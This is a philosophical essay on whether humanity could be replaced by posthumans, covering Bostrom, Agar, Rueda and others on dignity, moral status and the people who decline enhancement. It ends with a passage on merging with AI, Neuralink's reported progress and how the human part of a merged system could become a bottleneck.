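Bostrom distinguishes two meanings of "dignity". One is moral status, especially the right to a basic level of respect. The other is excellence or nobility, which people have in very different amounts. He argues that posthumans could have both, since they could be owed the same respect as us and some might be morally better than any human. Dignity, he writes, consists in what we are and what we could become, "not in our pedigree or our causal origin". Our cities, telephones and knowledge of the stars might already make us look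 posthuman to a hunter-gatherer, yet we have not lost our moral status.

For moral status, the philosopher James Wilson, whom Vaccari discusses, gives a more exact reason. Following John Rawls, Wilson says that a person needs the capacity to understand and act on principles of justice, and the capacity to form and pursue an idea of a good life. Anyone above the threshold is a full person, so having more of these capacities doesn't bring a higher status. (Buchanan is also doubtful that there could be a status above ours, while Nicholas Agar thinks it possible.)

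Dignity as excellence is more contested. In later work Bostrom drew on the philosopher Aurel Kolnai, who tried to describe how we experience dignity in other people. The New Atlantis' *Commentary on Bostrom* objects that he leaves out Kolnai's nuance and uncertainty, and passages that warn against the kind of world Bostrom hopes for. If dignity in this sense includes restraint or accepting limits, people who could alter themselves at will might find it harder to achieve.

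Bostrom's argument about moral status is convincing, and it removes one reason to dread our successors. But it doesn't establish whether they would be a continuation of humanity. If origins are irrelevant to dignity, the beings in the killing case have as much dignity as anyone's grandchildren, so humanity could be replaced by beings who deserve every right we have.

### Whether it would be good to become posthuman

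In his 2008 paper, Bostrom claims that some possible posthuman lives would be very good, and that for most people now alive there are ways of becoming posthuman that could be good for them. He sets aside feasibility, cost and the effects on society.

On Nick Bostrom's definition, a posthuman needs only one *general central capacity* far beyond what any living human could reach without new technology. He lists three of these capacities, which are healthspan, cognition, and emotion, where emotion includes the ability to enjoy life and respond fittingly to other people. Someone who stayed fit until 170 would qualify, even with an ordinary mind.

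Much of Bostrom's case is that people already want more of these capacities. In one survey he cites, only 27% of respondents said they would like to live to 100 or beyond, but 64% said yes when later asked whether reaching 100 would be worth a careful diet, exercise and giving up alcohol and tobacco. Bostrom suspects that people who say they don't want longer lives assume the extra years would be sickly.

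He also compares us to a tribe that has always lived in a narrow valley. A sage climbs the ridge and sees plains, forests and the sea, and the tribe could reasonably suppose that something out there is valuable. Similarly, he argues, far more thoughts, feelings and ways of living are possible than human brains can manage, and it would be surprising if the best were all within our reach. However, the sage has seen the plains, while we have not seen these other ways of living, and the tribe might be able to breathe only in the valley.

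The second claim is harder to defend. It might be better to be Joseph Haydn than an ordinary man, Joe Bloggs, but Bloggs would not benefit from turning into Haydn if he lost his memories, goals and personality, because he would no longer exist. Bostrom thinks a person could survive becoming posthuman. Identity is most likely to survive if the person chooses each step freely, changes gradually, gains new abilities without losing old ones, and keeps their memories, relationships and many basic desires. He compares this to growing up. An adult has vastly greater capacities than the infant she was, and we would think it a misfortune if she had never developed them.

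Some would object that what is good for a thing depends on its kind, so a clover gains nothing by becoming a rhododendron. Bostrom replies that people, unlike plants, have interests that depend on what they care about. And if our purpose is to use our reason, as Aristotle thought, we have grounds for becoming posthumans who can reason better.

This second claim applies to only some of the six cases. In the growing implant, the same person lives through the change and could meet most of Bostrom's conditions for at least part of the fifty years. In slow editing and the one-generation switch, the posthumans are different people who are born that way, so only the first claim applies to them. That claim gives us a reason to be glad if such people exist, but we could be glad for them and still think they have replaced us.

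### Vaccari's objection

Vaccari thinks the transhumanist project depends on showing that posthumanity would be better than present humanity, and that nobody can show this. To compare the two, we would have to imagine posthumans as people like us whose lives we could judge by values we hold now. Those values would also have to be widely shared, or one group would be setting the direction for everyone. But posthumanity would be the combined result of many separate choices by people with different aims, so we don't know what we would be endorsing.

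Vaccari finds four possible foundations for posthuman value in Bostrom's writings and rejects them all:

- *Benefit to the individual.* We can judge that a long, happy life is better than a short, miserable one. But this only helps with particular comparisons, and we can't foresee which lives an enhanced child will be choosing between when her own turn comes.
- *Intrinsic value.* Perhaps better memory or intelligence is good in itself. Vaccari borrows an example of a woman called Cynthia, whose great empathy could have made her a fine social worker. She uses it to sell non-existent properties to pensioners.
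- *Shared value.* Most people may want to be healthier and cleverer, but transhumanist ideas have had little influence in Latin America and a cool reception in Japan.
- *Values we can't yet appreciate.* On a dispositional theory of value, something can be among our values now if we would value it once we were fully acquainted with it. For Vaccari, this amounts to asking us to accept an unknown as a reason.

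Vaccari quotes Agar, who compares Bostrom to a home buyer prepared to "purchase sight unseen". Agar adds that new capacities could bring unwelcome values. For example, posthumans with a keener sense of smell might enjoy the scent of dog excrement, but that gives us no reason to help our children enjoy it too.

Some of these objections are too strong. Cynthia shows that empathy can be misused, but so can good health, and parents are still right to want healthy children. Bostrom says only that such things normally make a life better. He also claims in the 2008 paper that some posthuman lives would be good, which is much weaker than saying that humanity should set out to become posthuman. Vaccari's argument works best against that project, especially when the posthumans are far off. We can reasonably say that another thirty healthy years would be good for most people, but we have much less basis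 for judging the lives of the fortieth generation of slow editing.

Vaccari accepts that if we can't know that distant posthumans would live well, we also can't reject enhancement on the ground that they would live badly.

### The reversal test

Our intuitions about enhancement may also be biased towards whatever we are used to. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) proposes a way to check. If someone thinks that raising human intelligence would have bad consequences overall, we can ask them whether lowering it would be better. If they think that would be bad too, they are implying that our present level is at or near the best one available, and they should give a reason for thinking so.

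LessWrong's *Reversal Test* applies the same question to lifespan. If living to 150 would be bad for us, would it be better to die at 50? Someone who thinks both would be worse must believe that about 80 years is close to ideal. This would be quite a coincidence, because our lifespan could have taken many values and evolution did not set it for our benefit.

A second version, the double reversal test, addresses people who say they simply prefer not to interfere. In this thought experiment, a poison enters the water supply and will slightly damage everyone's brain. Doctors offset it with a gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by the same amount. Years later the poison begins to disappear, so everyone will become cleverer than people are today unless somebody acts. Hardly anyone would put the poison back, though we should want to if the higher level of intelligence were worse.

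Bostrom and Ord's reversal test allows people to justify preferring the status quo by showing, for example, that the transition would be costly or the risks too great. Clarke (2016) argues that Bostrom and Ord overlook another way to meet the burden of proof, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they think. G. A. Cohen, who valued human nature for being ours, could object to changes in either direction without claiming that our present level is the best.

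The test also works better for quantities like intelligence than for humanity. We can ask whether people should have more or less memory, but there is no obvious scale on which we could be more or less human. In slow editing, each generation might apply the test, find no good reason to stop at its own level, and go one step further. All forty decisions could be sensible, and the test would still not have shown whether humanity was continuing.

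### Agar's middle position

Agar accepts moderate enhancement but rejects radical enhancement. In *Humanity's End* (2010), he defends what he calls species-relativism about valuable experiences, the view that members of one species can rightly value experiences and ways of living that have no value for members of another. Radical enhancement could therefore cut us off from experiences that give our lives meaning, however good the replacements were by posthuman standards.

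In Bostrom's description of the early stages of becoming posthuman, you stop spending weekends in the pub talking about football with old friends, and find new friends who discuss things that now seem more important. Bostrom counts this as an improvement. Agar could say that you have lost some friendships, and that the only reason you don't mind is that you can no longer enjoy them. The change looks much worse if we judge it by the values you had beforehand than if we ask you about it afterwards.

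Bostrom's reply to this sort of worry is that people who learn to appreciate Schoenberg can still love folk songs, and that enhanced people could find harder challenges when the old ones became too easy. He could also point out that children lose their delight in peekaboo as they grow up, and we don't try to prevent it. But growing up leads children into a life they share with the adults around them, while a radically enhanced person might leave everyone behind.

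Agar's appeal to species is awkward, since someone with a growing implant remains a member of *Homo sapiens* however strange her pleasures become. His argument is more convincing if it is about beings with very different capacities, whatever their species. It is strongest when one person undergoes the whole change, because that person had the human goods and lost them. In slow editing, each child grows up with goods suited to its own capacities, so the human goods disappear without being taken from anyone. In the one-generation switch, parents keep their own capacities but may be unable to share much of what they care about with their children, which is a loss to them.

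### Whether we have a duty to create better successors

Some defenders of enhancement hold views that would oblige us to do much more than permit it. Julian Savulescu's principle of *procreative beneficence* is that people who are going to have a child should choose, from the children they could have, the one expected to have the best life. The principle doesn't require anyone to have children. Rueda (2022), in *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity*, asks what follows if we apply this reasoning to the whole species. It would then apply only if humanity is going to have descendants, and that condition seems to hold, since most people want humanity to have descendants of some sort. On this reasoning, if posthumans would have the best lives, we should create them.

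Rueda calls the result the *Principle of the Best Interests of Posthumanity*, a moral duty to direct enhancement towards a posthuman existence "substantially more valuable than its predecessors". Savulescu himself comes close to this view, writing that we might have reason to create vastly superior lives "rather than continue the human line". Derek Shiller reaches a similar conclusion about artificial successors.

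The principle could even imply a duty to go extinct. A utilitarian who cares only about total well-being has no reason to favour our species. If each posthuman life contained twice as much well-being as a human one, six billion posthumans would be better than ten billion humans. Rueda sets out this reasoning to reject the principle, and makes three objections.

The *replacement problem* concerns the transition from humans to posthumans. Many people would refuse to take part, so humans and posthumans would probably live side by side, perhaps with new inequalities or violence. A defender of the principle could say that a mixed world is still better than one without posthumans. Rueda answers that the principle's goal is complete replacement, which a mixed world would not achieve.

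The objection from *intergenerational justice* is that earlier generations would make the sacrifices while posthumans received most of the benefits. Money spent on redesigning the species could have gone to fighting poverty, and research animals would suffer. Early generations would gain something from their own enhancements. But posthumanity might never arrive, because an asteroid or a nuclear war could end the project after people had already made the sacrifices.

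Rueda adds that many utilitarians would reject a project with a low chance of success, but that depends on the size of the gain and of the sacrifice. Suppose an all-human future would be worth *V*, a posthuman one 2*V*, and failure would leave us with *V*. If the project requires a sacrifice of *C* and succeeds with probability *p*, it is worth trying when *pV* is greater than *C*. Someone who expects the future to last for millions of years will think *V* is enormous, so even a tiny *p* could be enough. The objection from justice is that it would be unfair to impoverish people for the sake of others who will be much better off. This objection is more secure because it doesn't depend on the total value.

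Rueda uses the term *alignment problem* for the possibility that posthumans may not value the traits we design them to have. Bostrom can reply that we already have good reasons to value health and intelligence. But transhumanists also say that we can no more imagine posthuman capacities than a chimpanzee can imagine ours. If so, we can hardly be confident about what would make posthuman lives go well. Posthumans might even decide that their lives were not good enough and replace themselves with something better.

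These objections count against a deliberate programme to replace humanity, but two of them depend on how the change happens. If everyone took part willingly and each generation benefited from its own enhancements, the replacement problem and the injustice would mostly disappear, but the uncertainty about posthuman values would remain. Slow editing could meet these conditions. Rueda acknowledges that even moderate enhancements, which people choose for their own benefit without aiming at posthumanity, might together produce a new species in the very long run, and leaves open what we should do about it.

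## A split into two species and the people who decline enhancement

Most discussions of posthumans imagine everyone changing together, but some people would surely refuse. Suppose that when slow editing begins, 5% of parents decline to edit their children and hope that their descendants will decline too. In a world of eight billion people, this group would number about 400 million. What happens to the group over forty generations depends a great deal on whom its members marry.

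If people who decline enhancement married at random, unedited people would probably disappear within about three generations. With 5% of people unedited, both partners would be unedited in only 0.25% of couples (0.05²). If every couple had two children, there would be 20 million unedited people in the next generation, about 50,000 in the one after that, and then probably none. If decliners mostly married each other, and only a tenth of each generation married out or changed their minds, about 1.5% (0.9⁴⁰), or six million people, would remain after forty generations, roughly a thousand years. Large families could reverse the decline, as with the Amish, whose numbers have grown for a century although some of their children leave. So decliners can last a thousand years only if they marry mostly among themselves, but that separation is also how one species splits into two.

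### What biologists would require

According to Rueda, definitions of a species generally combine shared ancestry, similar genomes and the potential to interbreed. Under the best-known definition, which gives most weight to interbreeding, two populations become separate species when they are *reproductively isolated*, meaning that something other than distance keeps them from exchanging genes. If that happened to the edited majority and the people who declined editing, slow editing would be cladogenesis, the splitting of a lineage, rather than anagenesis, change within a single lineage.

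A reproductive barrier can operate before conception. Kornienko (2025), in *Creating Superhumans, Disrupting Human Nature*, describes finches that flew from one Galápagos island to another and bred with the locals. The hybrids had much larger beaks, which the local birds found unattractive, and within two generations the hybrids were breeding only with each other. Kornienko thinks edited people might likewise lose all romantic interest in the unedited, but expects occasional marriages between the two groups unless a totalitarian state prevents them. A few such marriages would do much to limit genetic divergence. A rule of thumb in population genetics is that one migrant per generation is enough to stop two populations drifting far apart, though the rule assumes that they diverge by chance, whereas here the divergence would come from parents choosing edits for their children.

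The barrier can also operate after conception, if embryos die or the children are sterile. Genetic differences have to be surprisingly large to produce this by accident. Any two people differ at about 3 million places in their DNA. A person and a Neanderthal differ at about three times as many, yet modern humans and Neanderthals had fertile children together after half a million years apart. Kornienko proposes 6 million differences as a lenient standard for a new species and doubts that enhancement would ever produce so many. But she accepts that the number of changes matters less than where they are. Gene editing could alter the genes that let sperm and egg recognise each other, for example, or rearrange the chromosomes so that a mixed embryo couldn't develop.

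She argues that nobody would do this, because it brings the child no benefit and makes it effectively infertile, so governments would ban it. That is convincing if edited people are a small elite, but weaker if they are 95% of the population, because a child who can't have children with people who decline enhancement could still have them with nearly everyone else.

Incompatibility might also arise as a side effect. In Reason's *Liberation Biology*, the Princeton geneticist Lee Silver predicts that geneticists will put packs of 30 to 100 genes on an artificial chromosome and insert it into embryos. A child with one edited parent would inherit an unpaired copy of it, which might reduce the child's fertility. But a clinic that could build such a chromosome could probably help a mixed couple have healthy children, so the barrier would last only as long as few people wanted children with someone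 from the other group.

Estimates of how long a split would take are very rough. Natural speciation by separation usually takes hundreds of thousands of years or more, and people on different continents spent many thousands of years apart without losing the ability to have children together. Kornienko suggests a thousand years for populations kept apart while one edits its genes, but calls the figure a "wild guess". It is also the length of slow editing. She concludes that only a totalitarian government with control over reproduction could create a new human species. But voluntary separation should be considered too, since a strict religious community can discourage outside marriages for centuries without help from a state.

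### Silver's two castes

Silver made the best-known forecast of a split. His *It's not the meek who will inherit* (Times Higher Education, 1998) describes an imagined Washington on 15 May 2350. A tenth of Americans are "GenRich", whose families have accumulated synthetic genes over three centuries, and they control the economy, the media and the entertainment industry. The other 90% are "Naturals", who do low-paid work, and their state schools teach only the skills those jobs need. GenRich parents press their children not to marry Naturals, and a survey of the few mixed couples finds that 90% are infertile. Scientists in the story expect two separate species by the end of the third millennium.

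Silver thought governments would struggle to prevent this. A nuclear weapon costs billions and needs materials that states control, whereas anyone could run a gene clinic as a small business.

His comparison with dogs weakens his argument. He points out that breeders turned wolves into poodles and St Bernards within a hundred generations, but those breeds can still interbreed with each other and with wolves. His GenRich also include separate lines of athletes, scientists and musicians, each accumulating different genes. Kornienko objects that parents would want such different things for their children that the enhanced would not form one genetic group. If accumulated differences stopped the enhanced from having children with everyone else, they might also stop the athletes from having children with the musicians.

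A reply to Silver in Beliefnet's *The Dawn of a Second Human Species* (2000) argues that new technologies usually become affordable within about fifty years, as television did, and that many countries would offer gene enrichment as a public service. It adds that if castes did begin to form, public outrage could end the market in genes as it once ended the market in slaves.

Silver later told Reason that he "basically" backtracked in the paperback edition of his book *Remaking Eden*, because enhanced genes would spread through the whole human gene pool over many generations. He said the worldwide spread of AIDS had shown that no human population is sexually isolated from the rest.

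These answers work well for Naturals, who would accept enhancement if they could afford it, but do little for people who refuse on principle, because making enhancement free doesn't address their objection. Like Silver, Beliefnet predicts that humanity will eventually divide into many species, but along lines of belief and ways of living instead of wealth.

### The fear of violence and the proposed treaty

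Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002), in *Protecting the Endangered Human*, fear that two human species would try to destroy each other. Posthumans would probably see ordinary people as inferior, even as savages "fit for slavery or slaughter". Ordinary people, expecting this, might kill the posthumans first. On this reasoning, even a side that isn't especially wicked has cause to strike if it believes the other will. The article therefore calls species-altering experiments potential weapons of mass destruction.

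Annas and colleagues propose a Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species. Member countries would have to ban starting a pregnancy with a cloned embryo, or with an embryo, egg or sperm deliberately altered in a heritable way. Both acts would become international crimes, and no country could join with reservations. The burden of proof would shift to people who want to alter the species, who would have to get the law changed first. They think that only a body representing everyone on Earth could make such a decision, and that the United Nations is the only candidate.

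With slow editing, it is hard to argue at any date that the decliners should strike first. In the early generations they might be able to win a war, but they would have little to fear from neighbours who are only slightly healthier. By the fortieth generation they might be terrified, but attacking a far cleverer population nineteen times their size would be suicidal. The one-generation switch is more dangerous, because frightened parents would for some years have power over children who were about to surpass them. In either case, a few fanatics with a terrible weapon might not care about the odds.

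Kornienko doubts that enhanced people would organise against everyone else. Mathematicians and professional basketball players have abilities far beyond the average and plenty of chances to meet, yet neither group has produced a supremacist movement. But mathematicians don't form a hereditary group, and most have parents and children who can't do their work. A better comparison might be with groups that people believed to be different by birth. proto.life's *True Human Diversity Is Finally Imaginable* (2020) notes that people have used tiny variations in skin colour, height or eye shape to justify slavery and serfdom. Kornienko herself thinks the public might treat edited people as another species even if biologists said they weren't.

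Others object that the treaty wouldn't work. Gregory Stock, who favours heritable modification, argued that every country would have an economic incentive to defect and capture the market. Governments have struggled to agree on even a narrower ban. The Center for Genetics and Society's *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations* records that UN members voted 80 to 79 in November 2003 to suspend talks on a French-German treaty against human cloning. National laws have gone further. The *Geneva Statement on Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020) counts more than 50 countries whose laws or regulations require restraint, 29 of which had ratified the binding Oviedo Convention.

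The proposed ban also fits its purpose badly. It would forbid correcting a single disease gene, which could hardly start a new species, but would apparently allow parents to choose among unaltered embryos generation after generation. Annas and colleagues could answer that a simple rule is easier to enforce, and that once parents may choose some traits, it will be hard to stop them from choosing others.

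The article makes membership of the human species central to human rights, which creates a deeper difficulty. The treaty's preamble raises the concern that altered people might lose their rights, but if rights depend on species, a new species might have none to begin with. Basing rights on being a person could cover both groups, though it would then matter whether all persons count equally.

### Whether posthumans could have a higher moral status

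Allen Buchanan distinguishes moral *standing*, which a being has if it counts morally in its own right, from moral *status*, which is comparative. A mouse may count in its own right but have a lower status than a person. Like James Wilson, he treats personhood as a threshold, which he sets at the capacity to reason about what to do, hold others to account and answer to them. Enhancement could therefore raise a sheep to the status of a person but couldn't raise a person any higher.

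Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, argues that there could be *post-persons*, whose moral status exceeds ours. He borrows from Thomas Douglas a distinction between strong and weak thresholds. No improvement raises a being's status once it is above a strong threshold, while above a weak one moderate improvements make no difference but bigger ones might. A language school uses weak thresholds when it puts students with quite different levels of Spanish in the same intermediate class but moves up anyone who improves enough. If the whole human range fits within one such class, all humans are equal in status, but there could still be a class above us.

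Persons are supposed to be *inviolable*, but the philosopher Jeff McMahan thinks inviolability comes in degrees, since we may sacrifice a few workers at a nuclear plant if that is the only way to save a town. If he is right, it could be harder to justify sacrificing post-persons than sacrificing us.

Buchanan's strongest point is that nobody can describe what would qualify a being for the higher status. Agar replies that we should expect this. If a post-person is capable of some superior form of practical reasoning, anyone who fully understood that reasoning could do it, at least haltingly, and would be a post-person too. He proposes that we defer to cleverer beings on the question, as he defers to mathematicians who tell him that 0.999... equals 1.

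The analogy is weak because mathematicians gain nothing if 0.999... equals 1, whereas posthumans who judged that they mattered more than the decliners would benefit from that judgment. Sincerity isn't much protection against this bias, since many slaveholders were sincere. The decliners would also have no way to check the reasoning. Agar makes it believable that we can't rule out a higher status, but that isn't a reason to grant it to anyone.

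### One rescue under each view

Suppose a ferry sinks in the fortieth generation of slow editing. Ruth, who declined enhancement, is on one raft, and Theo, one of the edited, is on another. A lifeboat can reach only one of them in time.

On Buchanan's view, Ruth and Theo are both persons with equal claims, so the crew could toss a coin. If another decliner were on Ruth's raft, the crew would have reason to save the two people there. Theo's brilliance gives him no higher status. It might still matter that he could expect another 300 years of life and Ruth only 30, as a doctor might give a scarce kidney to the younger of two patients. Decliners could therefore come second in many emergencies despite their equal status, because equal status doesn't stop us from comparing how much each person would lose.

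Agar thinks Theo's needs should take precedence if he is a post-person, and the crew should go to him, perhaps even if there are several decliners on the other raft. McMahan's view matters more when saving people requires killing someone. Even if it would be right to drown one innocent decliner when that was the only way to save 1,000 others, it might still be wrong to drown Theo to save them.

Agar concludes that nobody should have created Theo, because post-persons would be especially needy, morally speaking, and we have no obligation to create them. If earlier generations had stopped in time, both rafts would hold ordinary persons and Ruth would have an even chance.

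Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, has some sympathy with the idea that post-persons are possible but denies that creating them must be wrong. The ferry case can illustrate his title. Without post-persons, there might be 100 such wrecks a year, each drowning one ordinary person. If post-persons designed better ships and there were only ten wrecks, ten decliners would drown each year even if every lifeboat passed them by. Ruth would then be safer despite her lower status. Douglas (2013) adds that ordinary humans could lose some of their immunity to permissible harm without making the overall distribution of that immunity worse, since others may gain it.

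*Is Agar biased against 'post-persons'?* (2013) also grants that post-persons are possible, but objects that Agar's argument favours mere persons. A sheep could complain about the existence of people on much the same grounds. Whether this objection succeeds depends on whether the good life Theo would have is a reason to create him. Someone who thinks we owe nothing to merely possible people can count Ruth's loss and ignore Theo's gain without bias, because nobody misses out if Theo never exists.

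### Whether declining would stay a real choice

Stephen Hawking predicted that unimproved humans would be unable to compete with "superhumans" and would presumably die out or become unimportant. This could happen without anyone being forced to accept enhancement. If most employers come to expect a memory that only edited people have, parents who would prefer a world without editing may still edit their children so that they can find work. That makes life harder for the children of those who still refuse. Brain implants could create similar pressure among adults. The twentieth of people who originally declined might shrink to those with the strongest convictions and those who can live without an employer, such as people with their own farms.

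Declining enhancement also affects descendants who had no say in the decision. Editing has to happen in a very early embryo to reach every cell, and Kornienko notes that treating a child after birth changes only some of them. So a decliner's daughter who envies her edited classmates can't simply get the same edits at eighteen. She can edit her own children, but the longer her family has refused, the more those children would differ from their parents. By the fortieth generation, a couple who gave in would face something like the one-generation switch, with a baby whose mind they could barely follow. Refusing would be hard to keep up at first, but over the generations it would get easier, and stopping would become more frightening.

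Laws could narrow the choice even if everyone had equal moral status. Most people consider twelve-year-olds persons, but twelve-year-olds can't vote or sign a mortgage because adults think they don't understand enough. An edited majority might see decliners the same way and, with good intentions, make decisions for them. Buchanan's threshold protects decliners from being sacrificed like animals, but it doesn't obviously protect them from this kind of paternalism.

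### Legal equality, territory and resources

Writers on a split into two species have said more about its dangers than about how to protect people who decline enhancement. proto.life calls for careful thought about rights and protections before the differences appear, which is sensible because those who decline would have the most bargaining power at the start.

*Legal equality* would have to include political rights as well as protection from violence. One way to secure it would be to fix the level of ability required for voting, making contracts and refusing medical treatment at roughly that of an ordinary adult today, so that the requirement couldn't rise as the majority improved. But the edited majority could repeal such a rule, and might honestly believe that a world too complicated for people who declined enhancement needed better voters.

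*Separate territories* would let the groups live by different rules. According to Beliefnet, several human species probably couldn't live peacefully on one crowded planet, even as equals, and some of them would probably emigrate into space. Separation would reduce the pressure on decliners to conform and the fear on each side, but it would make speciation more likely by ending the marriages that connect the two populations. If the edited people left, the decliners would keep the Earth, but if the decliners had to move to a reserve, they could end up on land nobody else wanted.

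*Guaranteed resources* could let people refuse enhancement without becoming poor. Suppose the law reserved 1% of the world's income for the 5% who declined. Each would have a fifth of the average income. After a century of 2% annual growth, that share would be about 1.4 times today's average, so decliners could live better than people do now while falling steadily behind their neighbours. That might suit a community that wants to be left alone. The guarantee would help less with things whose price depends on what others can pay, such as land, and a community that can't afford land will find it hard to raise large families.

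### If the decliners dwindle

Even if the protections hold and nobody attacks the decliners or takes away their votes, there could still be fewer of them in each generation until the last one dies of old age.

In the original slow editing case, the whole population changed together, so there was no last *Homo sapiens*. If some people declined and their line later died out, there would be an identifiable last one. Finneron-Burns includes human bodies in her definition of humanity, so for her this would be the end of humanity if the edited people no longer had human bodies. Someone who defines humanity by descent would say that one branch of it had ended and a much larger one had survived. That person would have called slow editing a transformation if everyone had taken part, and it would be odd to withdraw that because a twentieth of the population refused.

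It matters why the number of decliners fell. If their children and grandchildren chose editing for their own families, the last decliner may leave edited great-grandchildren who know the family stories. The group has disappeared, as a family's old religion can, but its descendants are part of what humanity has become. If the decliners had few children because they couldn't afford homes, their lines ended. Their replacement would have taken centuries and broken no law, and many of them would have seen it coming, but calling them unharmed would mean counting only violence as harm.

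## Merging with AI and the shrinking human share

Advocates of merging with AI fear that everyone alive could end up like the last decliners. If machines come to think much faster and better than any human, all of us with ordinary brains will belong to the slower population, so the advocates propose joining the faster one.

### The case for merging

The inventor Ray Kurzweil has been making this case for decades. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he predicted that AI would reach human level around 2029 and, according to Fortune (2026), that humans and computers would essentially merge around 2045. He told Fortune (2013) that in the 2030s computers the size of blood cells would enter the brain through the bloodstream and connect it to the cloud, extending the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain that does most of our reasoning. He added that phones are already "brain extenders",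 though few are physically connected to us.

In September 2026 Kurzweil became an adviser to Subsense, a start-up that wants people to inhale nanoparticles that can read and stimulate neurons under the control of a magnetic cap. The company has so far experimented on mice, and the cap it showed visitors was a mock-up, according to Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*.

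Elon Musk describes the mind as a stack of layers. According to the website Recall's summary of his 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, the primitive limbic system supplies basic desires such as food and sex, the cortex tries to satisfy them, and our computing devices make up a third layer. The connection between the second and third layers is the weak point. Fortune (2024) reported that Musk said AI would get "bored" waiting for people who communicate at a few bits per second. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. He hoped Neuralink's implants would reach 100 bits per second, then 1,000, and "maybe" a million within five years, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*.

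Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on superintelligence, wants to delay having children until Neuralink or something like it can make them more intelligent, according to *Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price* (Olson, 2026).

In *The Merge* (2017), Sam Altman argued that two species that both want to be dominant will fight, so it would be better for everyone to be on one team. He called merging with AI "probably our best-case scenario" and thought it had already begun, since phones direct what we do and social media feeds determine how we feel. Without a merge, he guessed, we would be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the main system.

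Altman defines merging very loosely. He says it could mean electrodes in our brains or just a close friendship with a chatbot, though the friendship would leave two separate beings who could still come into conflict. His more recent statements sound milder. In 2025 he wrote that "the merge happens slowly", as TechRadar reported, and in May 2026 he wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them. The Nation (2026) compared the May 2026 statement with the 2017 essay and doubted that he had changed his mind.

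The entrepreneur D. Scott Phoenix made the newest version of the case for merging at the TED conference in April 2026. He predicted that a colleague of yours would get a brain chip first, and that you would hold out for a while, as people did with smartphones, then give in because "the advantages of integration will be hard to compete with". The Center for Genetics and Society (2026) includes these remarks in an extract from a Politico article that is sceptical that a merger is imminent. According to a summary by Recall, *Why Humans Should Merge with AI* (2026), Phoenix thinks that AI will replace us if it stays separate. The summary also says he compares merging with the origin of complex cells, when one microbe took in another, which became the mitochondrion, the part that supplies the cell's energy.

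The comparison to mitochondria is less comforting than Phoenix seems to intend. The mitochondrion's ancestor was a free-living bacterium, probably with thousands of genes. Human mitochondria have 37. The rest disappeared or moved to the cell's nucleus, and no mitochondrion can live on its own. The merger was a great success for the cell, and the mitochondrion survived inside it because it kept doing one useful job.

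### What implants could do by late 2026

The medical editorial *Tech oligarchs on the brain* (2026) reported in January that Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes and that surgeons had so far placed it only in the motor cortex, which controls movement. When the patient tries to move a paralysed hand, the electrodes pick up the brain activity, and software turns it into movements of a cursor or a robotic arm.

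Neuralink implanted its first patient in January 2024 and had 21 participants two years later. In November 2026 it announced that more than 30 people had taken part and that the US Food and Drug Administration had allowed it to start a "pivotal" trial in people with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026) explains that the approval covers only the trial and that the company still can't sell the device.

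An able-bodied person using a mouse transmits 8 to 10 bits per second on average, by Neuralink's figures. Several Neuralink participants have reached that range, and one passed 10 in his first week. Others have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) collects these numbers, which all come from the company. Neuralink's next goal is 140 words a minute, about the speed of conversation, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026).

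BrainGate, an academic group, reported a slower system in March 2026. The faster of its two test users typed 22 words a minute, with 1.6% of the words wrong. According to Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026), a predictive language model does the final processing before the text appears, so even in this system a machine helps choose the words. Phone keyboards do much the same, and nobody thinks they write our messages for us, but it is hard to say how much prediction would change that.

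Other companies want to avoid electrodes or collect more data from them. Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, raised $252 million in early funding, partly from OpenAI, to develop interfaces that use ultrasound, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface startup*. Paradromics claims more than 200 bits per second in its own benchmark tests, but this figure measures the information its device collected, and a patient may not be able to express anything that quickly.

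These devices already help patients a great deal, but they are very early steps towards merger. They read intended movements and restore abilities that most people have. None of these results shows a healthy person thinking better because of an implant.

Governments have reasons to develop brain interfaces further. NSCEB (2026), a paper from the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, expects that countries could use them to control drone swarms "at the speed of thought". It also warns that China has no privacy rules specific to brain data that would slow it down.

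### How the human part becomes a bottleneck

Suppose the technology works as well as its advocates hope. The *vestigial human problem* is the worry that the human part of a merged system would soon contribute too little for anyone to keep it for its usefulness. niplav, in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, sets out the main reason, which one can put in steps:

1. At first the AI is weaker than the person at most tasks, so the AI's limits hold the pair back.
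2. The AI improves every year and the brain doesn't.
3. Once the AI is better at most of what a task needs, the human steps hold the pair back. The brain is slow, and somebody or something has to translate the machine's increasingly strange concepts into human ones.
4. Pairs that send fewer steps through the brain now do better than pairs that send more.
5. Systems with no human in them do best of all.

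A formula that computer engineers call Amdahl's law shows how strong this pressure could be. Let *h* be the fraction of steps that must pass through the human, and let the machine do each of the other steps *s* times faster than a brain could. Compared with a brain working alone, the whole system is faster by a factor of

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*).

The table takes *s* to be 1,000. These figures are only an illustration, since nobody has measured *h* or *s* for a merged mind.

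| Share of steps in the brain | Speed of the whole | Share of the time that the human steps take |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 100% |
| 10% | about 10 | 99% |
| 1% | about 91 | 91% |
| 0.1% | about 500 | 50% |
| None | 1,000 | None |

When the human share of the work is 10%, improving the machine barely helps. Making it a thousand times faster again would raise the speed of the whole from 9.9 to just under 10 times that of a human working alone, whereas cutting the human share to 1% would make the whole nine times faster. This creates pressure to reduce the human share. In the case of the growing implant, the brain does only a thousandth of the thinking after fifty years, but this takes up half the time, so removing the brain's part would double the speed.

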